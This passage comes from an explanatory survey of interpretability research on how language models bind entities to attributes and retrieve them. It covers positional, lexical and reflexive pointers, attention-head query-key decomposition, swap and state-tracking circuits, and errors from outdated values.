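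A more decisive experiment would change the word stored at "Ann" without changing whatever the pointer matches there. A true pointer would then fetch the new word, while an unfinished "Ann" should still make the model more likely to answer "Ann". Prakash and colleagues did something similar for order of mention when they swapped the drinks' ordering IDs but left the words in place. This is harder for a reflexive pointer, because the pointer may match part of the entity's own identity. Researchers would first have to separate the part of the vector at "Ann" that serves as the address from the part that becomes the answer, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not do.

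## How the three mechanisms combine into one answer

When the copied vector leads to three different groups, the model must still give one answer. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger found that the three mechanisms' contributions roughly add up, and they wrote a short formula that predicts how likely each entity is to be the answer.

### A bell curve and two spikes

Let $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ be the numbers of the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms lead to in the patching experiment. For each group $i$, the formula of Gur-Arieh and colleagues gives the entity in the role asked for a score of

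$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\, \mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\},$$

and a softmax over all $n$ groups turns the scores into probabilities.

The first term is a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on the positional index. Its width depends on where in the list that index falls:

$$\sigma(i_P) = \alpha\left(\frac{i_P}{n}\right)^2 + \beta\,\frac{i_P}{n} + \gamma.$$

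The area under a bell curve is fixed, so a wider curve is also lower. A single weight, $w_{\text{pos}}$, can therefore produce a strong, precise signal at the ends of the list and a weak, blurred one in the middle. The researchers fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the data, so the formula does not force this shape. When the target was in the middle of its group, for example, the fitted curve was narrow for the first groups, wider in the middle of the list and narrower again towards the end.

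The other two terms are spikes. The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\}$ equals 1 for the group that the lexical mechanism leads to and 0 for every other group, so the term adds nothing to neighbouring groups. Each spike has a separate weight for every place in the list. With 20 groups, the formula has 44 adjustable numbers in total.

A lexical spike can override a blurred positional signal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are 20 groups, $w_{\text{pos}}$ is 20, the lexical spike is always 4, and there is no reflexive spike. Let $\sigma$ be 1 at the start of the list and 4 in the middle. If the positional index is 10 and the lexical index is 14, the bell curve adds 1.99 to the tenth group, 1.93 to each of its neighbours and 1.21 to the fourteenth. The spike raises the fourteenth group's score to 5.21, so the softmax gives it 74 per cent of the probability and the tenth group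 3 per cent.

| Positional index | Lexical index | Likeliest group | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 14 | 74% |
| 1 | 14 | 1 | 94% |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 87% |
| 10 | none, because the queried word is absent | 10 | 11% |

In the second row, the same spike is outweighed by a narrow bell curve that adds 7.98 to the first group. The third row resembles an ordinary prompt, in which the signals agree. In the last row, only the bell curve is left, as in the tests where a pointer had no target, and the ninth, tenth and eleventh groups together receive just 32 per cent.

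### What "95 per cent agreement" means

To fit the formula, the researchers ran gemma-2-2b-it on the task about musicians at a festival, with 150 interventions for each of the 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 combinations of the three indices. They converted the model's scores for the 20 candidates into probabilities and averaged them within each combination. They fitted the formula to 70 per cent of the resulting 8,000 distributions and split the rest equally between validation and testing.

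They compared each predicted distribution $p$ with the measured distribution $q$ by their Jensen–Shannon similarity. If $m$ is the average of the two, this is

$$\text{JSS}(p, q) = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i}.$$

It equals 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no possible answer in common.

| Version of the formula | Target first in its group | Target in the middle | Target last |
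|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Bell curve only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| All probability on the positional index | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula averages 0.95, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe as 95 per cent agreement. This figure measures how similar the formula's distributions are to the model's, not how often the two favour the same answer. If the formula gave two candidates 55 and 45 per cent, and the model gave them 45 and 55 per cent, the similarity would still be 0.99. The measured distributions are also averages over 150 runs, so the formula could match an average spread over three groups even if the model was confident of a single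 group in every run.

Retrieval by exact position scores 0.44 on average, lower than the 0.50 for a uniform guess. Answers close to the predicted position don't count towards this score. If the model chose the exact positional answer 20 per cent of the time, as it did in the middle of the list, the similarity would be about 0.39 however close its other answers were. The bell curve alone scores 0.69 to 0.84. A large part of the improvement over the earlier account therefore comes from letting position be imprecise, and the rest comes from the two spikes.

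The ablations also show that the importance of each spike depends on the target's position in its group. When the target comes first, as in "Who loves pie?", leaving out the lexical term lowers the fit by only 0.01, while leaving out the reflexive term lowers it by 0.26. When the target comes last, the lexical term matters and the reflexive one hardly does. For targets in the middle, removing either term lowers the fit by less than 0.10, and removing both lowers it by 0.12. These ablations remove terms from the formula and leave the language model intact, so they show which terms the formula needs to describe the patched runs. The results are consistent with the independent argument from word order.

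The result also holds for a second task and a second model. The full formula scored between 0.92 and 0.95 on a sports task in gemma-2-2b-it and on both tasks in qwen2.5-7b-it. Replacing the bell curve with measured positional distributions raised the score for gemma-2-2b-it on the music task only to between 0.96 and 0.98, so the bell curve works almost as well.

### Signals that strengthen or suppress each other

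The three contributions affect each other somewhat, although the formula treats them as independent. In one set of runs, the positional index stayed at 6 and the reflexive index at 14 while the lexical index varied. When the lexical index was close to the positional index, the lexical signal strengthened and the positional signal weakened. When the lexical index was close to the reflexive index, the lexical signal weakened. The lexical and positional signals did not affect each other when their indices were far apart.

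Addition explains part of the first effect, since a spike near the centre of the bell curve starts from a higher base, but it cannot explain why a signal weakens. The softmax makes candidates compete for probability, but it cannot explain the weakening either, because these changes already appear in the scores before the softmax. The additive formula still fits well, so these interactions probably matter little on average. They would matter most when two indices are close together, which is the case in a minority of the 8,000 combinations.

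### Why the width and the weights vary

The bell curve describes the blur in the middle of the list but doesn't explain it. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, offers a geometric explanation. Zhou measured how the last token's vector changes when the question switches from one stated fact to another, and averaged this change over many prompts. Adding the average change to the vector in a new prompt often made the model answer from a different fact. With four facts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered from the intended one 84 per cent of the time, even though the names and foods were new.

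In lists of up to eight facts, the vectors that point to successive facts form an ordered chain, and the later ones lie closer together. The further a fact's vector was from its nearest neighbour, the more reliably the edit reached that fact. This distance explained 82 per cent of the variation within models. Such crowding would widen the bell curve, because the same small error in a pointer would more often lead to a neighbouring group.

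Zhou's results in Qwen only partly match the fitted curve. Edits reached the first fact most reliably (82 to 95 per cent of the time), became less reliable towards the middle, and in most lists improved only slightly at the last fact. The last group's advantage therefore seems less secure than the first group's.

The weights also depend on how a model encodes position. Enouen and Galhotra compared 13 models that rotate queries and keys according to token position in every layer with nine that vary this encoding across layers. After patching, the positional mechanism explained the most answers in all 13 models with the same encoding throughout, while the lexical or the reflexive mechanism explained the most in all nine with varying encoding. In Qwen2.5-72B, the positional mechanism explained 46 per cent of the answers and the other two together 25 per cent. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma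 4, the figures were 17 and 61 per cent.

These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also examined small models that other researchers had trained with the same settings. In one version, half the layers could attend only to the nearest 128 tokens, and only those layers encoded position. This reduced the ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive ones from 0.30 to 0.14. Limiting the range of attention without removing position from the other layers did not have this effect. A linear probe for an entity's place in the list also became less accurate, falling from 95 to 83 per cent, while the probe for its paired object was about equally accurate in every version.

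The shift improved results on one retrieval task and worsened them on another. When a question asked for several values stored under one key in a long text, the version with less positional information scored 81 per cent, against 35 for the standard one. When the model had to choose the right key from four that shared two of their four words, the version with less positional information scored 57 per cent, against 85 for the standard one. A precise match on content is less useful when several candidates have similar content.

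### Filler text and the "lost in the middle" effect

Real documents rarely state 20 similar facts in a row. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore put increasing amounts of their entity-free filler between the groups in the box task, up to 500 tokens each time. In gemma-2-2b-it, the mixture of mechanisms changed little at first, even when the prompt was ten times as long.

With more filler, the lexical mechanism lost influence, while answers at or near the positional index became slightly more common. The positional signal also became more diffuse. At 10,000 tokens of filler, this signal had almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first group, but remained stronger in the second half.

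The researchers suggest that this could explain the "lost in the middle" effect. If the lexical signal fades while the positional signal blurs, the model has no precise way to identify a group away from the ends. The patching results show the change in the signals, but the link to wrong answers is a hypothesis. Patching shows which signal the model follows when the signals conflict, but in an ordinary question even two weak signals would point to the same group. The pattern also doesn't quite fit, because the weakest region ran from the second group through the first half of the list, which would put the dip in accuracy before the middle.

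Another possible explanation is the bias that Chowdhury found in untrained networks, which does not depend on entities. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) instead explains the effect as an adaptation to training, in which some predictions depend on recent text and others on text from much further back. These explanations are compatible, since a bias in the architecture could make some positions harder to learn to use.

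The effect itself has become much less universal. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) recalls large drops for facts in the middle of the text in GPT-3.5 and Llama-2, but found none for simple factual questions in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, inserted invented facts at ten depths in condensed versions of Balzac's novels and tested four commercial models from 2025. The results differed sharply by model:

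- Gemini-2.5-flash and Deepseek-v3.2-chat found explicitly stated facts almost perfectly at every depth.
- ChatGPT-5-mini fell to about 80 per cent halfway through the text.
- Claude-4.5-haiku had a clear U-shaped curve, and its accuracy on questions that required an inference fell to nearly 50 per cent in the middle.

Open models still show the effect too, but researchers can reduce it. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) found the U-shape in three sizes of Qwen3 and flattened it by increasing attention to the middle passages. Additional training on long texts reduced the dip in Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, according to *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026). *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) describes a training method that removed the dip from the older Vicuna-7B and improved performance at the middle positions by up to 18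 points. The architecture may therefore favour the dip, but it does not make it unavoidable.

The task matters as well. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) tested instructions at five places in a file and found no U-shape in how well coding agents followed them, although it could not rule out a small one. No later question names a standing instruction, so a model may not have to look it up in the same way.

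Models that find facts well by content can still do badly when asked for an item by its position. *The Position Curse* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 misidentified the second-to-last letter in a list of four 27 per cent of the time. With lists of 20 letters, Qwen3.5-9B was right 84 per cent of the time when counting from the start, but only 16 per cent when counting from the end. One reason for the errors may be that such a question names no entity from the list, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms have no word to start from. The large gap between the two directions suggests that the model also has trouble converting "second from the end" into a place in the order of mention.

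### How many pairs a small model can hold

A mixture of signals can still fail when there are too many pairs to keep apart. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) measured this limit in small open models in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*. Their prompts assign one task to each of $K$ entities, sometimes add unrelated filler, and then ask for one entity's task. They defined capacity, $K_{50}$, as the number of assignments at which recall has fallen halfway from its single-assignment level to chance.

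Across 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters, capacity grew roughly as $N^{0.82}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, so doubling a model's size multiplied its capacity by about 1.8. A coarser test of 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters found limits from 3 to 24 assignments, the most the test could measure. In this wider range, size predicted the limit poorly. The Pythia models stayed between 3 and 6 from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, while Qwen2.5 rose from 3 at half a billion parameters to at least 24 at 3 billion, then fell to 16 at 7 billion. The median was 3 for models with training recipes from before 2023 and 16 for those with newer recipes.

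These limits depend on the task. In the patching studies, where full sentences stated the facts, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and other models answered nearly all of the questions about 20 groups. Unrelated text lowered the limits. With eight assignments, adding 256 tokens of it reduced median recall in eight models from 54 to 20 per cent.

The curves measure behaviour and do not show which mechanism fails. Ravulapalli and Chadha illustrate this with a simple model in which a value survives with probability $s$, the network finds a surviving value with probability $a$, and it guesses otherwise. If a guess is right with probability $b$, recall is

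$$p = b + (1 - b)\,s\,a.$$

With $b = 0.04$, a recall of 52 per cent could mean that half the values are lost and the network retrieves all the others, or that every value survives and the network retrieves only half of them. In a lookback, the first case would be a missing payload, and the second would be a pointer that fails to match its address.

Ravulapalli and Chadha tried to predict which individual questions seven models would get wrong. They scored each predictor by how often it ranked a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is chance. An entity's place in the list scored between 0.59 and 0.84, and adding the overlap between the entities' vectors raised the score by less than 0.005. Place in the list did not predict which wrong answer a model would give, because wrong answers did not come disproportionately from neighbouring entities. Recall was best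 at the start of the list and did not recover at the end, possibly because 256 tokens of filler separated the last assignment from the question.

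## How attention heads match pointers, and what they do when a fact changes

The patching experiments described so far show what the last token refers to, but not what a single attention head compares to determine where it attends. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues split this comparison into a part that depends on order of mention and a part that depends on the queried word.

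### Splitting one match into two

A dot product is a single number, so a high score does not reveal why two tokens match. Lee and colleagues therefore collect two sets of query-key pairs. In one set, the key shares a chosen feature with the query, such as the place in the order of mention. In the other set it does not, while everything else stays the same on average. For each set, they average the matrix $qk^\top$, which contains the product of every number in the query with every number in the key. The difference is the *contrastive covariance*:

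$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[qk^\top \mid \text{feature matches}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[qk^\top \mid \text{feature differs}\right].$$

Suppose that queries and keys have only two numbers, one for order and one for the word, and that each number is 1 or −1 equally often. When the order matches, the product of the two order numbers is always 1, and when it differs, the product is always −1. If the words agree equally often in both sets, the product of the word numbers has the same average, $c$, in each. Then

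$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & c \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & c \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and only the order is left. Real heads mix their features across many numbers, so the researchers apply singular value decomposition to $\Delta C$. This gives the directions in which queries carry the feature and the matching directions for keys. The number of directions needed to account for 99 per cent of the matrix's squared size is the feature's dimension.

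Lee and colleagues first tested the method on small attention heads they had trained on data with two known features. The method found the correct dimensions as long as the head had room for both features. When the features together needed more dimensions than the head had, the head represented them in overlapping directions, and the method could not separate them properly.

They then gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 3,000 prompts. Each prompt put nine objects in nine boxes, with statements such as "the jam is in box Z", and asked which box held one of the objects. Nine heads attended to the correct box at least 30 per cent of the time. The queries came from the last token and the keys from the boxes' letters.

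To isolate order, the researchers used the same objects in shuffled order, always asked about the same one, and compared the correct box with the other eight. The correct box also matches the question's object, so this comparison could pick up some information about the word, which is why it matters that they later tested the directions on questions about different objects. To isolate the word, they copied each prompt and replaced the object in both the statement and the question, for example changing "jam" to "pen". Box Z has the same place in both versions, but its key can carry a reference to the jam only in the original.

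In most heads, information about order took up only two or three dimensions of the keys, and information about the word took up nine or ten. In 1,000 new prompts, the researchers swapped these parts of the keys between the correct box and a randomly chosen one. Swapping either part moved some of the head's attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. Single heads therefore use both kinds of information at once, which fits the roughly additive formula of Gur-Arieh and colleagues.

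The attention score is linear in the query, so it also splits into an order part, a word part and a remainder. In one example, the word part contributed more than the order part, and each also gave some weight to a wrong box. The softmax suppresses such errors when the correct box has clearly the highest total score.

These experiments measured where heads attend, and the model's answers might have changed less than the attention did. The experiments also could not have found a reflexive pointer, because they tested only for order and word pointers. In this task the box comes last in its clause, where reflexive retrieval is rare anyway.

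A similar mixture had already turned up in the much older GPT-2 small. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied sentences in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, so that the next word should be "Mary". Certain heads tell later ones to avoid the repeated name. The researchers varied the position and the identity of that name separately in the heads' output. The lead of "Mary" over "John" was close to

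$$2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}},$$

where each $S$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. Position had more than twice the effect of identity, although "position" here probably means the distance between the two mentions of John.

### Rewriting the record or redirecting the lookup

In the examples so far, every fact in the prompt stays true until the question. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied what happens when a fact changes. In their main example, Box R contains the rabbit, Box S contains the sock and Box T contains the toy. Next come the instruction "Swap the items of Box S and Box R" and a question about what Box R contains, to which the answer is now "sock".

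Later text cannot change the vectors in the opening sentences, so a model that keeps an up-to-date record of all the boxes has to write a new record during or after the swap sentence. Oh and Demberg call this a *global state update*. To answer the question, the model would then only have to read the new entry for Box R.

Under their alternative, *retrieval-conditioned rebinding*, the original record stays in use. The model keeps some compact information about the swap and applies it when the question arrives. In terms of binding IDs, the tags shared by the members of a pair, Box R and the rabbit have ID 0, Box S and the sock have ID 1, and Box T and the toy have ID 2. A swap of boxes $i$ and $j$ changes which ID the model looks for:

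$$\rho_{i,j}(i) = j, \qquad \rho_{i,j}(j) = i, \qquad \rho_{i,j}(m) = m \ \text{ for every other ID } m.$$

For a question about Box R, the ID changes from 0 to 1, and the model fetches the sock, which has had ID 1 since the beginning. For a question about Box T, the model still fetches the toy.

Oh and Demberg used interchange interventions on 300 examples to trace how each piece of information reached the answer in Gemma-2-9B. Information about the sock went directly from its first mention to the last token, in the later layers. It did not pass through an updated vector for Box R, which is the route one would expect if the model made a new record. Information about the two boxes affected the answer mainly from the swap sentence onwards. The pattern was the same with five boxes and an additional, irrelevant swap.

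They also compared two places where an updated record might be, the full stop after the swap sentence and the colon at the end of the prompt. Patching the full stop affected the answer for only one box, while patching the colon had a stronger effect whichever box the question named. The colon result is weak evidence, because everything that determines the answer has to pass through the last token under either hypothesis. The full stop result is evidence against a complete new record at that token, but the model might still spread such a record over several words of the swap sentence.

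### Path patching

To find the attention heads involved, Oh and Demberg used *path patching*, which Wang and colleagues had introduced in their study of GPT-2. Ordinary patching replaces a head's output for every later part of the network. Path patching changes only what one head, the sender, passes to another, the receiver:

1. Run the model on an original prompt and on an altered one, and save the output of every head.
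2. Run the original again with all heads fixed at their original outputs, except the sender, which gets its output from the altered prompt. Save the query, key or value that the receiver would now compute.
3. Run the original once more and replace only this query, key or value. Everything after the receiver responds normally.
4. Measure how much the answer changes.

Holding the other heads fixed in the second step blocks any influence through them. Patching the receiver's query, key or value separately also shows whether the sender affects where the receiver attends or what it copies.

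Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths through a network. They point out that it locates a computation but does not explain it, and that its results hold only for the kind of text tested. In a small two-layer model, they found that the simplest paths in the standard explanation of induction heads accounted for only 28 per cent of those heads' effect on the model's predictions. Adding a few more paths raised this to 49 per cent.

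Oh and Demberg worked backwards from the answer in Gemma-2-9B, as Prakash and colleagues had done with seven boxes. They selected heads in five stages and then dropped those that contributed less than 1 per cent, which left 38 of the model's 672.

| Group | Heads left | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| A, answer retrievers | 11 | attend to the correct object and raise its score |
| B, dereferencers | 17 | pick up the updated reference and steer group A |
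| C, position updaters | 9 | find the box that the swap leads to |
| D, swap position transmitter | 1 | carries box information along the swap |
| E, binding anchors | 0 | record which box the original statement is about |

With every other head fixed at its average output, the 38 heads chose the correct object 89 per cent of the time, against 100 per cent for the full model. Random sets of 38 heads scored 34 per cent, about what guessing among three objects would give. The average margin in favour of the correct object fell more sharply than accuracy did, from 8.87 logits in the full model to 2.76.

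The model may still need a record of the original pairs even though group E is empty, because removing a head's output leaves the rest of the residual stream in place, and that may already contain the information. The group names come from the earlier circuit and served as a guide to interpretation, so the groups' roles needed separate tests.

| Model | Heads in the circuit | Full model | Circuit | Random heads |
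|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 38 of 672 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83 of 768 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

### Sending the heads to another sentence

If group B follows a pointer, changing where it attends should change the answer. Oh and Demberg replaced these heads' attention weights at the final colon in the original run with those from a counterfactual run. The heads then used the counterfactual run's attention pattern to read the contents of the original prompt.

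In the counterfactual, Box S comes first and contains an egg, and Box R comes second and contains a tree. After the swap, the answer for Box R is "egg", which is in the first sentence. The first sentence of the original is about the rabbit, so a pointer to that place should now lead to "rabbit", which is wrong in both prompts. The score of "rabbit" rose by 6.79 logits, which multiplies its odds against any word with an unchanged score by almost 900. The same change in group A raised it by 2.17 logits.

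As a control, the researchers used a counterfactual with new objects but the boxes in their original order, so that the answer "egg" was in the second sentence. The copied attention weights pointed to the same place as the original ones, and the score of "egg" rose by only 0.26. The small rise is unsurprising, because attention weights contain no words and "egg" does not occur in the original prompt, so the heads could not copy it. The control shows that the procedure does not raise scores indiscriminately, but the evidence for a pointer is the large rise for "rabbit".

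Group B had a similar role in Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, but not clearly in Llama-3.2-3B. In all three models, changing group A's attention raised the score of "egg" in the control. Oh and Demberg take this as a sign that group A retrieves the object itself, though it is hard to see how attention weights alone could bring in a word that isn't in the prompt.

### Changing the query, the keys or both

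The next experiment tested whether group B finds its target by comparing binding IDs. Over 100 prompts with varied words, Oh and Demberg averaged the heads' queries for each ID that the question required, and their keys for each ID in the opening statements. The difference between two averages gives a direction from one ID to the other, the same idea that Feng and Steinhardt had applied to the residual stream. The researchers then made three kinds of change:

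- In the query-side intervention, they moved the query from ID $i$ to ID $j$.
- In the key-side intervention, they left the query alone and exchanged the two IDs in the keys.
- In the combined intervention, they did both.

As a simplified case of matching, suppose (1, 0) stands for one ID and (0, 1) for the other, and the head attends to the key that equals its query.

| Change | Query | Key of the original pair | Key of the other pair | Head attends to |
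|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | original pair |
| Query | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | other pair |
| Keys | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | other pair |
| Both | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | original pair |

Changing only the query or only the keys makes the head attend to the wrong pair, but changing both restores the match. As with Feng and Steinhardt's exchanged tags, damage from the changes would not explain this recovery. If the head responded only to its keys, changing the query as well should make no difference, so the recovery is good evidence that the head compares the query with the keys.

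The main measure was the change in the natural logarithm of the ratio of attention on the other pair to attention on the original pair. A value of 2.66 means this ratio grew about fourteenfold.

| Change | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | −0.28 | −0.12 | −0.10 | 0.17 |
| Query | 2.66 | 0.26 | −0.46 | 0.18 |
| Keys | 2.08 | 0.29 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
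| Both | −0.12 | −0.04 | 1.69 | 0.98 |

Gemma-2-9B clearly shows the predicted pattern. Its answers also shifted with its attention. The other pair's object gained 4.25 logits on the original one after the query change and 3.51 after the key change. The two changes cancelled less completely in the answers than in the attention, as making both still left a gain of 1.57, compared with 0.48 for a random direction. Gemma-3-12B shows the same pattern, but its effects are so small that they add little evidence.

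The researchers also changed the boxes' keys and the objects' keys separately in Gemma-2-9B. Changing only the boxes' keys moved attention by 1.92 but hardly affected the answer (0.04), while changing only the objects' keys moved attention by 2.25 and the answer by 4.35. This makes sense if the head attends to both words of a pair but gets the answer from the object.

In the Llama models, only the key changes had much effect, and adding the query change did not undo them. Oh and Demberg conclude that these models carry the binding information mainly in the keys. The result for Llama-3.2-3B was almost the same when they used only questions the model answered correctly, so its lower accuracy does not explain the difference.

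Still, a head that selects the right pair needs a query that varies with the question, or it would attend to the same ID every time. The Llama heads may encode the requested ID in a way that a difference between averages does not capture. Oh and Demberg acknowledge that their method could miss information this way in general. Lee and colleagues found aligned order information in both queries and keys in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although their task had no swap and they chose heads differently. The weak query effect may therefore reflect the method or the choice of heads more than a different way of retrieving.

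### Putting, removing and moving

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies the same question with a wider range of changes. Each prompt places objects in seven numbered boxes and then gives up to twelve instructions, such as "Put the watch into Box 1", "Remove the jar from Box 2" and "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1". It ends with "Box 1 contains the". The researchers ran most of their experiments on CodeLlama-13B and repeated several on Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-2B.

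They trained linear probes on the last token to find out whether it contains the state of every box or only the queried one. One set of probes predicted where every object was. For objects mentioned in the prompt, its accuracy stayed below 30 per cent in CodeLlama-13B, where chance was about 12 per cent. The other set predicted only whether an object was in the queried box, and its accuracy reached nearly 90 per cent, where chance was about 50. Probes on the instructions did not find a running record of the affected boxes either.

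Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant information from all the instructions in parallel. If it instead worked through the changes one by one in successive layers once it had the question, the box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents, but the researchers found no such sequence.

The probes for the final contents are more convincing than the failure to find a full record, because CodeLlama-13B often loses track of the contents and so may have no good record to find. After two relevant changes, it listed the exact contents only 29 per cent of the time, even without empty boxes. Llama-3.1-70B performed better and showed the same pattern, but it was still right only about half the time after two changes when the prompt contained no examples.

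The model processes "Put" much like an ordinary statement. Path patching found four groups of heads that do this, similar to those in the earlier seven-box circuit. Many of the heads that fetch the object were the same for original and added objects, but the heads that link an object to its box were mostly different. Both circuits passed the object's place through nearly the same subspace.

"Remove" works differently and less reliably. The model attaches what Tang and colleagues call a "remove tag" to the object named in the instruction, and later ranks that object lower as an answer. Probes could detect the tag at both the object and the box number, but the removed object returned to the answers only when the researchers erased the tag at the object. The tag that the model uses therefore marks the object as removed but doesn't record which box it was removed from.

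This is enough as long as every object occurs in only one box. Tang and colleagues predicted three situations in which it should fail and wrote 300 prompts for each.

| Situation | Example | Object wrongly left out, CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from a box that lacks the object | the hat is in Box 3; "Remove the hat from Box 0"; what is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Two objects with the same name | a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3; remove the one in Box 0; what is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
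| Object removed and put back | remove the peach from Box 1, put it in Box 0; what is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The case with two pills is the clearest, since in the hat example a reader might take "Remove the hat from Box 0" as a slip for Box 3. In prompts where the model had failed, erasing the tag restored the missing object 59 to 74 per cent of the time in the first two situations. In the third, it did so only 24 per cent of the time in CodeLlama-13B, probably because the model must also register that "put" came after "remove".

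### One swap is an easy case

Both studies found that models do most of the computation only when they reach the question, and that they retrieve objects from the positions where the prompt mentions them. Oh and Demberg note this agreement. But Tang and colleagues found that models then gather information in parallel, while the circuit for the swap is a chain in which each group of heads depends on the previous one.

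The wording of the instructions may explain this. "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1" names the object, so a model can find the apple by looking for instructions that mention Box 1. "Swap the items of Box S and Box R" names no object, so the model has to get from Box R to Box S before it can find the sock. Tang and colleagues' probes also targeted objects, so they would have missed an intermediate reference to another box.

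A single swap does not require much updating, because the right answer is always in the other box that the instruction names. Several swaps would require the model to apply the remapping repeatedly, starting with the latest. Suppose that a second instruction swaps Box S and Box T. To find what Box T now contains, a model has to go from T to S and then from S to R, which leads to the rabbit:

$$\rho_{0,1}\big(\rho_{1,2}(2)\big) = \rho_{0,1}(1) = 0.$$

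The version with an irrelevant second swap does not test this. Oh and Demberg also used only single-token objects and boxes named with letters, and they leave applying their method to "put" and "remove" for future work. Their evidence against a global record therefore covers one very regular kind of text.

Transformers can learn to combine changes before they answer when the training task requires it. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained or fine-tuned models to predict where objects end up after a series of rearrangements. Some models learned something like an associative scan, which merges neighbouring rearrangements into larger ones, so eight rearrangements take three rounds of merging. Others first used parity, meaning whether the rearrangements amount to an odd or even number of swaps, to rule out some final arrangements. Tang and colleagues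 suspect that their own prompts gave models little reason to combine changes because the prompts name the objects outright.

### Old facts that still match

If the original statements stay in the prompt, their keys can keep attracting attention after the facts have changed. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with repeatedly reassigned variables. Of the 333 times Qwen2.5-7B got the current value wrong, it gave an old value of the same variable 331 times. The model made almost no mistakes in equally long prompts without reassignments.

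The model's activations still contained the current value. In a second set of prompts, dialogues about changing preferences, a linear probe on the last token gave the current value an average probability of 85 per cent even when the model answered with an old one. But the heads attended more to old values in wrong answers than in correct ones. Old values' share of the attention on current and old values combined was 19 percentage points higher, after adjusting for prompt length.

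The softmax helps to explain why more updates make the task harder. Suppose the current value has a scaled score of 2 and each old value has a score of 0. With one old value, the current one gets

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + 1} \approx 0.88$$

of the attention they share. With eight old values, it gets $e^2/(e^2 + 8) \approx 0.48$, although its own score is the same.

Guo and colleagues tested the role of the keys by pairing 120 prompts that the model failed with versions it answered correctly, in which the earlier assignments belonged to other variables. Copying the old values' keys from the successful runs into the failed ones closed 49 per cent of the gap in the answers' scores, while copying the current value's key widened the gap by 21 per cent. The errors therefore came more from old keys that still matched than from a faulty key for the current value.

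The researchers also corrected many errors by raising the attention scores of the current value and lowering those of the old ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the dialogues rose from 42 to 89 per cent, and every answer that had been correct stayed correct. A separate program had to identify the current value, so the intervention does not improve the model's own ability to select it.

Much stronger models can fail on long histories even when they write out their reasoning. Guo and colleagues gave logs of 2,048 operations to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, both since succeeded by newer models, and asked for the current state. GPT answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude answered 18. Nine of Claude's other responses hit the length limit. When the prompt stated the final state, both models answered all 40 correctly.

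## Chains of references and how training produces them

When a prompt swaps the contents of boxes twice, a model has to follow a chain from one box to a second and then to a third. Short programs contain simpler chains of this kind. To find what the program "a = 5, b = a, c = b, print c" prints, a reader looks up c and gets b, then looks up b and gets a, then looks up a and gets 5.

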